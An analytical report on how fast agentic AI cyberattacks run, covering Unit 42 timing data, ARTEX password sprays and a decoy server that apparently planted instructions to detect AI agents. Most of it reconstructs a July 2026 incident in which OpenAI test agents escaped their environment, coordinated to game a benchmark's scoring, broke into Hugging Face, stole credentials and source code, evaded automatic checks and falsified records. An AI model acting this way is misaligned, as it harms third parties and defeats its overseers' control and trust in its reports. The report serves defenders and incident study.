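The start and end times of an attack don't show whether the attacker worked quickly or just took fewer breaks. A log that timestamps every command can help distinguish the two. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), the Unit 42 study behind the Jerusalem Post's "1600% faster" headline, used command timestamps to compare people with agents. It examined more than ten campaigns from July to September 2026, whose victims included government bodies, manufacturers, hotels and schools. In each campaign, the attacker planted a web shell (a small program that accepts commands through a web page) on a vulnerable server, then handed the intrusion to an AI agent.

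The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over, a 17-fold difference. The human figure comes from timestamps, unlike the incident responders' estimates in weeks. But some of the difference may come from the type of work, because the person gained access and made the important decisions, while the agent did the reconnaissance and much of the routine work that followed.

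Faisal, who gives the fullest press account of the study, does not say which campaigns the medians come from. The campaigns differed greatly in size, so if Unit 42 pooled all the commands, one campaign with 8,000 commands would count as much as ten with 800 each.

If the analysts used speed to decide whether an agent or a person was in control, the two medians would differ regardless of who was typing. Suppose a person pastes in a few commands at a time and then stops to read the results, leaving gaps of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40 seconds. An analyst who attributes every gap under 10 seconds to an agent would find a median of 2 seconds for the "agent" and 25 for the person. Unit 42 also had other evidence, such as the style of the commands, so the 17-fold difference is probably not just a result of sorting by speed.

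### From 1.4 seconds to 10.5

Faisal gives totals for two of the attacks. In the shorter one, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 distinct commands. It started from the web shell and ended with a map of the victim's cloud, website and databases. The longer attack lasted 12 days and used more than 8,000 commands.

| | Shorter attack | Longer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | about 800 | over 8,000 |
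| Reported time | 140 active minutes | 12 days, pauses included |
| Average time per command | 10.5 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Time needed at 1.4 seconds per command | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Time needed at 23.9 seconds per command | 5.3 hours | 53 hours |

The Jerusalem Post equates 800 commands in 140 minutes with one every 1.4 seconds, but the average is one every 10.5 seconds. Both figures can be right because 1.4 seconds is a median, so half the gaps could be much longer. If that median applies to this attack, the shorter half of the gaps took up at most 400 × 1.4 = 560 seconds, or about 9 of the 140 minutes. The longer half took up the other 131 minutes, more than 90% of the agent's active time, and averaged almost 20 seconds each.

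The 800 commands are distinct, so repeats could explain some of the difference. To explain all of it, the agent would have had to run about 6,000 commands, using each one seven or eight times on average.

Dividing the human median of 23.9 seconds by the agent's average of 10.5 gives a ratio of 2.3, which probably understates how much faster the agent was. People also have long gaps, when they look something up or take a break, so their average is probably well above 23.9 seconds. If it is twice the median, the agent was about 4.6 times as fast. If people's gaps are as uneven as the agent's, the agent was 17 times as fast, the same as the ratio of the medians. Calculating the actual ratio would require the average gap during the periods of human control.

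### What fills the longer gaps

Each gap includes the time to choose a command and the time to run it, but an agent doesn't have to choose its commands one at a time. It can write ten in one reply and run them in quick succession. The gaps within the batch then include almost no decision time, because the agent chose all ten commands in the longer gap before it. If 700 of the gaps in the shorter attack lasted 1.4 seconds, the other 100 would average about 74 seconds. In that time, a model could read a lot of output, a slow search could finish, or a person could read and answer a message.

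Parallel work also shortens the gaps between commands in a combined log without making any single process faster. It probably raised GTG-1002's request rate in much the same way. The Jerusalem Post describes agents that modified code to start several processes at once and map a victim's payment systems.

In another campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows one and began planting web shells there within two minutes. Over the next 26 minutes it planted them in more than 40 places, or about one every 39 seconds. Each may have taken several commands, but a person with a prepared script could probably have matched that pace.

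During some of the longer gaps, the agent may have been waiting for its operator. People decided, for example, when an agent should attack the payment system or set up a lasting way back in, and some attackers edited their instructions during the attack. The victim's log doesn't include the messages between operator and agent, so a ten-minute wait for an answer can look like a ten-minute search. If the log records when each command finished, an analyst can rule out a slow search. A crash or a spending limit could still explain the pause, but a change of goal straight afterwards would suggest that a person had stepped in.

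The total of 140 active minutes also depends on how long a gap between commands has to be before the analyst treats the agent as inactive. Twenty ten-minute gaps would add 200 minutes to the active time with a 15-minute cut-off, and nothing with a five-minute cut-off.

### Little sign of round-the-clock work

Neither attack provides good evidence that agents work through the night. An attack "across two days" could last a few hours on either side of midnight or almost 48 hours. If it lasted almost 48 hours, the agent would have been active for only about 5% of that time.

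In the longer attack, 8,000 commands at 10.5 seconds each would take about 23 hours, but the attack lasted 12 days. So either the agent was idle for more than 90% of the time, or it worked much more slowly than the agent in the shorter attack. Faisal doesn't say when any pauses fell, so they could have been nights, waits for the operator or deliberate delays.

A person who averaged 23.9 seconds per command could have run the same 8,000 commands in 53 hours. That is less than seven eight-hour days, so they could have finished within the 12 days without working nights or weekends. This estimate is generous because it treats the human median as an average, but it shows that the attack did not need an agent's speed. The operator may have benefited more from avoiding 53 hours of work than from the speed.

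The two researchers make a stronger claim in The Jerusalem Post, describing intruders "jumping from one company to another in a matter of seconds". The gaps between commands don't support this, because they measure activity within a campaign, not the time between victims.

### Telling an agent from a script or a person

A very short gap between commands makes it unlikely that a person typed each one, but a script could also produce it. A simple script can't sensibly change plan after a failure, but a person can, so the most useful timing is how long the attacker takes to respond fittingly to an unexpected result. If an attacker repeatedly reads an unfamiliar error and deals with it within a few seconds, neither a script nor a person is a good explanation. The published medians don't isolate these response times, because they also include gaps in which nothing unexpected happened.

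| Sign in the log | Unlikely explanation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of commands a second or two apart | A person typing | A script, or a person pasting in prepared commands |
| A new approach after a failure | A simple script | A person, or a script with a list of alternatives |
| A fitting response to a surprise within seconds | A person typing, or a simple script | A script whose author foresaw the surprise |
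| Headings and long explanatory comments | A person typing quickly | A person running a script that a chatbot wrote |
| Notes on why to take the next step | A script written in advance | A person's own notes, or a deliberate false trail |

Some of Faisal's examples are stronger evidence of adaptation than others. One agent tried five methods of privilege escalation in turn, which a script could also do. When ready-made programs failed, the same agent built its own on the victim's machine, which is harder to script in advance.

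At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent failed on its first attempt to get cloud credentials, then succeeded with another method. It surveyed 20 cloud services across eight regions and went after payment and financial data as soon as it found the names of the storage areas. A script could check all 160 combinations of service and region and search the names for the word "payment". Choosing well among names that nobody had anticipated is better evidence that a model was involved, but a person could also do it, so an analyst would need to know how quickly the attacker chose after seeing the names.

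The agents' writing style was a clearer sign of AI use. They organised their commands under section headings in every campaign, and analysts could see notes on the agents' reasoning in more than half. But if Unit 42 found the campaigns partly by searching for such headings, that would help explain why all of them had headings, and the search would have missed agents that didn't use them. Headings also show only that a model probably wrote the commands. A person may have asked a chatbot for a script and then run it by hand, without using an agent.

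Faisal reports that attacks are becoming harder to trace to a particular group because agents write new code for each victim. Yet the same use of headings appeared in more than ten campaigns. If the attackers all used the same agent software, the headings may identify that software, and the 1.4-second median may describe one program rather than AI agents in general.

Analysts can check their judgement of which commands came from an AI when they have direct evidence of AI use, such as the calls to AI models that Unit 42 observed in its ten-hour case. They could label the commands from the victim's log alone, then compare the labels with the times of the calls. Logs from practice networks and professional penetration tests would provide more commands whose author is known. Faisal gives no error rate for the signs of AI use in Unit 42's study, so readers can't tell how many of the commands behind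 the 1.4-second median came from a person or a script.

### 2,900 log-in attempts a minute

The ARTEX attacks show that a high rate of activity reveals little about AI. ARTEX is the open-source system of agents that the FBI's November alert was about. *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Chinese state-aligned group that used ARTEX over four days in October. In a password spray, an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. The group's spray reached 2,900 attempts a minute, or about 48 a second, across 2,250 organisations that use Microsoft's online office software.

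A person can't type 48 passwords a second, but an ordinary program can send them once a person or an AI agent has started the spray, without a language model choosing each one. SC Media's *Microsoft Azure's CLI target of automated password spray attacks* reports that the security company Huntress saw more than 81 million log-in attempts in two weeks of June. That averages about 4,000 a minute, day and night, which is faster than the ARTEX spray and went on for longer, but scripts do this kind of repetitive work well. The attackers got into 78 accounts, or about one for every million attempts.

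The ARTEX spray probably did not run at full speed for long. According to Todd's account of the FBI alert, the same group failed to sign in more than 151,000 times over five days. At 2,900 attempts a minute, that would take about 52 minutes. If both figures describe the same spray, it was idle or much slower for most of the five days.

An agent is more useful once an attacker has a working credential. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who had ARTEX search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secret keys that applications use to log in. Agents then used the compromised applications to take various actions inside the organisations that owned the keys. A script can search for keys and test them, but it is harder to write one that works out what each key gives access to and what to do with it. The time from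 finding a key to stealing data with it is therefore better evidence of an agent's speed than the number of log-ins per minute, though a script written for one common kind of application could also be very quick.

ARTEX has spread to several kinds of attacker. In October, a criminal group began using it against financial organisations, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups, including Chinese and North Korean ones, that were using it to "accelerate their existing workflows" in reconnaissance, attacks on credentials and attacks on web applications. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) goes further and calls the attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". Microsoft's wording is safer, because a group can speed up its reconnaissance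 without shortening the rest of the attack by much.

Traces of a known agent system are stronger evidence of AI than fast commands. But they can't show that an agent chose a particular command, and because at least six groups use ARTEX, its traces do little to identify the attacker.

### Decoys that question the attacker

Defenders can also ask the attacker a question and time the answer. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, began doing this in late 2024 with a honeypot, a decoy server with no legitimate users. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade says the server's text contained instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. A person could follow them too, so Palisade also measured how quickly the answer came back. In about three months, it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents.

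When agents are this rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test catches every agent but wrongly flags one ordinary attempt in 100,000. It would raise about 81 false alarms among 8.13 million attempts, ten times the number of agents Palisade may have found. If one attempt in a thousand came from an agent, the same test would catch about 8,100 agents and raise about 81 false alarms. Signs that were nearly useless by themselves in 2024 could therefore be quite reliable now, but only if agents have become much more common among the attacks being tested.

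Eight in 8.13 million attempts also understates the share of attackers who were using agents, because one simple script can make thousands of attempts and the test misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions. An agent's quick answer on a decoy shows only how fast it handled one short exchange.

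## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person planned or directed the attack. Investigators have both the victim's logs and the AI company's records, whereas for most intrusions they have only one or the other. Both companies have published dated accounts of the attack, and three outside researchers analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

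The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Some of its tasks are probably impossible, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 ended up sharing an improvised message board. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded from the transcripts that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring software.

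### From Thursday to Monday

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The first and last are the limits of Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered |
| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that it found exposed online |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal internal information |
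| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| Sunday 12 July, before about 05:00 | Agents have high-level access to several clusters |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |

According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that software manages as one system. In two of the clusters, they created their own programs. In another, their administrator-level access let them read the inventory but not change it, so they did not fully control that cluster.

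Hugging Face published its reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity | Average time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance | 76 seconds |
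| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code | 22 seconds |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | Exfiltration, keeping access and cleaning up | 45 seconds |

Progress was slow on Friday, partly because the agents had to wait for people. Some used the exposed credentials to request access to private datasets, and not every owner replied. Hugging Face's website also rejected some agents as bots. Many others were still trying different ways to cheat on the test.

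The peak on Saturday followed the discovery at 04:38. Once a second agent had reproduced it and posted the method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of agents on the message board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI had also started new batches of agents on Friday and Saturday, which added to the number taking part. At 16:07, an agent ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers, and the others began spreading from there.

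The count halved on Sunday because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30. They included all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. If so, the drop was unrelated to the agents' speed or Hugging Face's defences, and the attack might have gone considerably further had the runs continued.

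About two-thirds of the recovered actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The dated events also occurred at all hours, including shortly after midnight and before dawn. This is better evidence of round-the-clock work than Unit 42's command logs provide, though daily totals can't rule out a pause of a few hours.

### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions spanning 107 hours and 46 minutes, an average of one every 22 seconds. One person working without sleep at the median human pace in Unit 42's study, 23.9 seconds per command, would have needed 117 hours to take as many actions. Even on the Saturday, three people working in parallel could have matched the pace.

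Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents in the attack, so the 17,613 recovered actions work out at about 25 per agent. If 500 of them were active throughout the Saturday, each averaged one recovered action every 94 minutes. Agents act far more often than that, so the record must be missing most of what they did. Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline from logs on one outside system that the agents used as a launchpad, and the agents did much of their work elsewhere. From 8 to 13 July they also posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, about four times the number of recovered actions. Many of these posts were unrelated to Hugging Face, but they give some idea of how much activity the record leaves out.

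The 22-second figure therefore doesn't describe the pace of any one agent, and the group as a whole was faster than that. The figure is fairly weak evidence that the attack's high total came more from the number of agents than from the speed of each one. A complete record might show hundreds of agents that were all individually fast.

It is also hard to tell how much time the extra agents saved. After the first discovery on Saturday, another 11.5 hours passed before an agent ran a command on a server. If 500 agents were searching for a way to do this, each independently and with the same small chance of success every hour, one agent alone would have needed about 5,700 hours on average, or eight months. If the successful agent got nothing useful from the others, it would have taken 11.5 hours by itself. The true figure is somewhere between these two.

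There are reasons to doubt the high end. Agents duplicated one another's work, and one coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". A single agent also made two of the three main discoveries, finding both the exposed credentials and the way to read internal information from a server. But sharing clearly helped the group once an agent had found something. Live credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were on the message board 26 minutes after an agent first got internal information from a server, and any agent that read the board could use them.

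Three searches for the next way in took 56 hours, more than half of the attack. The first began at about 08:00 on Thursday, when an agent asked the others for Hugging Face credentials, and nearly 26 hours passed before one of them found any that worked. The next two searches took 19 and 11.5 hours. In terms of the earlier formula for elapsed time, the agents needed many attempts for each step that mattered, so the length of the attack depended only partly on how quickly they made each decision.

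The intrusion looks slow beside ordinary crime, though the two aren't directly comparable. The average breakout time in CrowdStrike's 2025 data was 29 minutes. On Saturday, the agents confirmed that they were running code on further Hugging Face servers 1 hour and 51 minutes after the first. They did so by repeating the original break-in, which isn't strictly the lateral movement that breakout time measures. Criminals also often start with a stolen password and a familiar routine, whereas these agents had to find unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems as they went. Nobody has estimated how long a team of people would have needed to do that, so we can't calculate a speed-up from the 13 hours.

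### Failed paths and a persistent model

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "went nowhere". Hugging Face argues that agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". The second claim is about persistence as much as speed, because an agent can keep trying at little cost to its operator after 50 failures, when a person may reasonably conclude that the task can't be done.

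MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the attacker rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed a path, but the transcripts show less consistent behaviour. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys on 13 July, one agent took the resulting error as a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that the path no longer worked. By then most of the coordinators had stopped, so fewer agents were left to suggest an alternative.

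A clearer example of a replaced path comes from the week before. The agents had overloaded an internal OpenAI service on 4 July, and OpenAI cleared an earlier message board from it and repaired the flaw they were using. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents recreated the board two days later by a completely different mechanism. They took less time than that, because OpenAI had paused its cyber tests and did not restart them until 7 July. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, the first runs began at about 21:00 that evening. An agent reached the internet at 00:06 the next day, and the first message on a new board followed at 16:01. The agents may therefore have needed only about three hours to reach the internet and 19 to start a new board.

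OpenAI attributes much of the incident to an unreleased research model that it calls "highly persistent". It had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. OpenAI also reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

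Task difficulty also mattered. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the 198 that no model has ever solved (22%) made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. It presents this as a risk of persistence, which is plausible, but an agent that runs for longer also has more time to come across the board by chance. The persistent model's 95% share is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI has not published how many runs each model had. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that model was more likely to join or just had more runs.

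Some of the persistence came from agents working together. The agent that started the main board was running out of budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. The first agent sent the second its notes, and the second went on to organise hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their runs also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn from the results. An attack organised this way can outlast any one agent's budget. Criminal groups can also keep going by working in shifts, but here the handover took a few messages.

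The agents were persistent but not efficient. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they did not submit them because they believed a second check would catch the cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents spent the next four days trying to get round the check they expected, and broke into another company in the process.

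### Choosing when the attack began

The 108 hours start with the first action that Hugging Face could recover. Other starting points are just as defensible:

| Start of the clock | Date | Time to the last recovered action |
|---|---|---|
| First message from one agent to others | 12 May | 62 days |
| Agents gain administrator rights on an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | 17 days |
| Agents reach the internet after OpenAI's repairs | 8 July | 5.6 days |
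| First action that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July | 4.5 days |
| First internal information from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 2.4 days |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 1.9 days |

The longest of these durations is about 32 times the shortest. A victim would normally count from entry, which gives the two and a half days that Hugging Face reports for the time inside its systems. Counting from May gives a duration closer to the long preparation of a human espionage campaign.

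The case for May is that the activity then was very similar to July's. Agents in other tests left one another messages, reached the internet and used exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. But the May activity on Hugging Face happened in an unrelated project, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. The service had also been rebuilt by July without the old messages, so the July agents could not simply continue from the earlier agents' notes.

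The agents may also have carried something over through training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the first message board, and training sometimes rewarded them for this kind of behaviour. The model that attacked Hugging Face may therefore have learned in May and June to look for other agents and for ways round its restrictions. Investigators should leave this training out of the length of the intrusion, just as they leave out a human hacker's years of practice, but an estimate of how long such an attack takes to prepare from scratch should include it.

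The end point of the 108 hours is also arbitrary, because the attack ended when Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents had not achieved their main objective, a general way to fool the scoring software, although OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives. There is therefore no time from access to goal to compare with a criminal's.

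### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that agents had taken over the internal service as administrators.
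- On 19 July at 12:03, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI to the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also stresses that the June alert did not stop the test.

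The sensors were therefore not the main problem, at least before July. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so an alert about an agent doing that was easy to explain away. After the outage, responders repaired the flaw and treated the matter as closed. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time. No single decision looks absurd, but each team saw only part of the pattern.

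The agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert came on 19 July. Responders began shutting down the tests within about five and a half hours. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

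Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first got information out of a server. The dwell time was therefore at most that long, much shorter than Mandiant's 2025 median of 14 days. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and linked several of them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The change suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response, though the company doesn't say so. The attack spread from one server to several clusters between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday morning, so a responder who first saw the alert on Monday would have been too late to prevent that spread.

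OpenAI claims that its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company built and judged the system with hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the test, which they did not do in June. OpenAI now requires staff to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

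### An accident as a guide to crime

OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately copy this kind of attack and improve on it. The incident supports that forecast in one respect, because agents found, shared and used new flaws in a real company's production systems without an operator. None of the practice networks tested all of this at once.

In July 2026, an attacker could not have bought the model that carried out most of the intrusion. The publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated the discovery that let agents run code on a Hugging Face server, but the cluster blocked its attempts to reach more sensitive information. This is a single case, and public models have improved quickly since then, as AISI's Zero Energy results show.

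OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Its later experiments found that the production version of its Codex software, with its usual instructions, cut the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original level. That result is reassuring about accidents but much less relevant to crime, because a criminal tells the agents to break in. The claim that OpenAI's production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe is more relevant to crime, but a model running on an attacker's own machines has no such filters.

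The scale would be expensive to copy. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets far beyond what its customers can use. If each agent cost $10 an hour, roughly what a run on Zero Energy cost, 700 of them would cost about $170,000 a day. A state or a successful ransomware group could easily pay that, but most criminals would probably use far fewer agents. The record doesn't show how much slower their attacks would be.

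In other ways a deliberate attack could be faster. A criminal would aim the agents at Hugging Face from the start, instead of letting most of them work on cheating schemes until Saturday, and would have no reason to stop the coordinators at 01:30 on Sunday. But a criminal would also have to worry more about being caught. The agents often tried to get past automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they tried to hide from people. Working more quietly would have meant fewer failed attempts on Hugging Face's systems, and the agents found their way in through those attempts.

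## Rebuilding a long attack from its logs

No single system recorded the Hugging Face attack from beginning to end, so its dates and daily counts come from reconstructions. Investigators start with telemetry, the activity records that systems produce automatically. They work out which records belong to the attack, the order of events and which events caused others. A mistake at any of these steps can distort the measured speed of an attack and the account of what the attacker did.

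### Five lines of an invented log

Suppose a company thinks someone has stolen one of its passwords. Out of many thousands of records, its investigators have picked these five:

| Line | Source | Recorded time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web server | 14:07:10 | A program opens a settings file |
| 2 | Web server | 14:07:12 | The program sends 400 unreadable characters to an outside address |
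| 3 | Log-in server | 14:03:30 | Account "backup" fails to log in to the payroll system |
| 4 | Log-in server | 14:03:41 | Account "backup" logs in to the file store |
| 5 | File store | 14:04:05 | Account "backup" copies a file called "customers" |

The records come from three systems. Without the web server's log, an investigator could easily mistake the other three lines for a fault in the backup software.

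**Aligning the clocks.** The web server's clock runs five minutes fast. The investigators discover this by comparing the times that the web server and the log-in server recorded for the same connection. After the correction, lines 1 and 2 happened at 14:02:10 and 14:02:12, before the log-ins. Without it, someone seems to have used the account more than three minutes before its password was stolen, and the attack seems to last 3 minutes 42 seconds instead of 1 minute 55 seconds. Even a two-second error would matter when comparing the gaps between commands across machines, since Unit 42's median gap for agents is 1.4 seconds.

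**Decoding the content.** The 400 characters are an encoded copy of the settings file, which includes the password for the "backup" account. An investigator who searched the logs for the plain-text password would have missed line 2.

**Grouping the records.** Lines 1 and 2 record the theft of a password, lines 3 and 4 record attempts to use it, and line 5 records the copying of a file. These five records cover only three steps, so the number of records is a poor guide to the number of steps.

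The investigators link the theft to the log-ins because both involve the same password. But the company's real backup program uses the same account, so they also check whether the log-ins came from that program's usual address.

**Separating real effects from failures and decoys.** The action in line 3 failed, and the file in line 5 is a decoy that the company filled with invented customer records. The attacker got a working password but no customer data. An investigator who went by the file name alone would have reported that the attacker stole customer records in under two minutes.

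### Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face's investigators did the same with far more records. Their main source was the log of the agents' outside launchpad. Schneier quotes the company as saying that it retrieved part of this log while it was stopping the attack. The launchpad had no direct connection to Hugging Face's clusters, so the investigators matched its records against the company's own logs to see what each action had done in the clusters.

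With help from a language model, Hugging Face grouped the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. It then arranged the clusters into nine phases.

Decoding the data that the agents had disguised made the biggest difference to what the investigators found. noze reports that it let them find four times as many exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, as a plain scan of the logs had. A company that relied on the plain scan would have left three-quarters of those secrets off its list of credentials to revoke. Even after this work, Hugging Face could read only "most" of the disguised material.

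Hugging Face says that using AI for the analysis let it do "in hours what would usually take days". Its estimate of days is plausible. At a minute per action, one person would need about 294 hours, or 37 eight-hour days, to review the whole record, and a team of ten would need just under four days. The hours seem to refer to the first analysis, which the company described on 16 July. Its detailed timeline came out on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended, so the full job of checking and writing took much longer.

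The investigators also had to work out which activity had done harm. According to noze, records of network traffic ruled out a bulk theft from one internal database that the agents had read. The agents also gained the ability to change the company's code, but a review found no unauthorised changes in what the company published.

Some of the material was misleading in ways that human attackers' traces rarely are. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security-training provider SANS, describes records full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

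### When the hosted models refused

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. An investigator has to submit real attack commands and stolen credentials and ask what they do, and an attacker might submit the same material. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported the refusal without naming the models, which noze later identified as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

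The team switched to GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It isn't clear how long the refusals delayed the team, but Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to set up a replacement during the emergency, which many victims would not have.

The refusals may be reasonable, because a model that decodes and explains an attack for anyone who claims to be a victim would also do so for someone who wanted to repeat it. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. But a provider has to verify who is asking when the victim has the least time to prove it. Lee advises companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need one, since an exception from a provider may not arrive in time.

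### The agents' own transcripts

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the attack from the agents' side. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, and the contents of the message board. They received the board as 1.2 million short entries, because the agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators reassembled these into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so they had to estimate when each action happened.

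They also tested how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though gaps in the transcripts reduced the share they could see to a little over 90%. Hugging Face could not easily run a similar check on its 17,613 actions, because it had no separate list of everything the agents did.

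The way OpenAI selected the transcripts affected the results too. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would tend to make the agents look more focused on Hugging Face than they were. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents had joined the attack, and substantially revised their report.

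Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, a person would need more than 33 hours to read the analysis, plus time to check it against the transcripts.

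Wijk and colleagues call their AI readers "often-unreliable". The readers often failed to highlight the most important findings and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. The investigators think a sensible person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but nobody had time to read that much material.

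A misread name can distort a reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture of what the other agents did, though they did not catch it lying. Having another company's model read a random sample of the logs would have been a useful check.

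Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Investigators should therefore check any log that an attacker could have altered against one the attacker could not reach.

### Scripts left on the public web

The third reconstruction, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026), needed no access to either company's systems. It began when three people at Parse, a start-up, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they found a dozen public web links, each holding a fragment of code. Together, the fragments made a script for examining Hugging Face's internal network.

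The agents had created almost a million such links, which had been publicly accessible for over two months. Over two weeks, the Parse team and several outside researchers reassembled more than 80,000 payloads (scripts and data the agents had prepared). Hugging Face had not known about this set of links, but it told the researchers that the payloads were duplicates of ones it already had from its own investigation.

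So Hugging Face may have learned little about the attack from the discovery, but outsiders gained evidence they could examine. In July, noze had pointed out that the detailed timeline was the victim's own account and that nobody independent had confirmed it. The payloads confirm parts of it. They also made new details public, such as the agents' searches of Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

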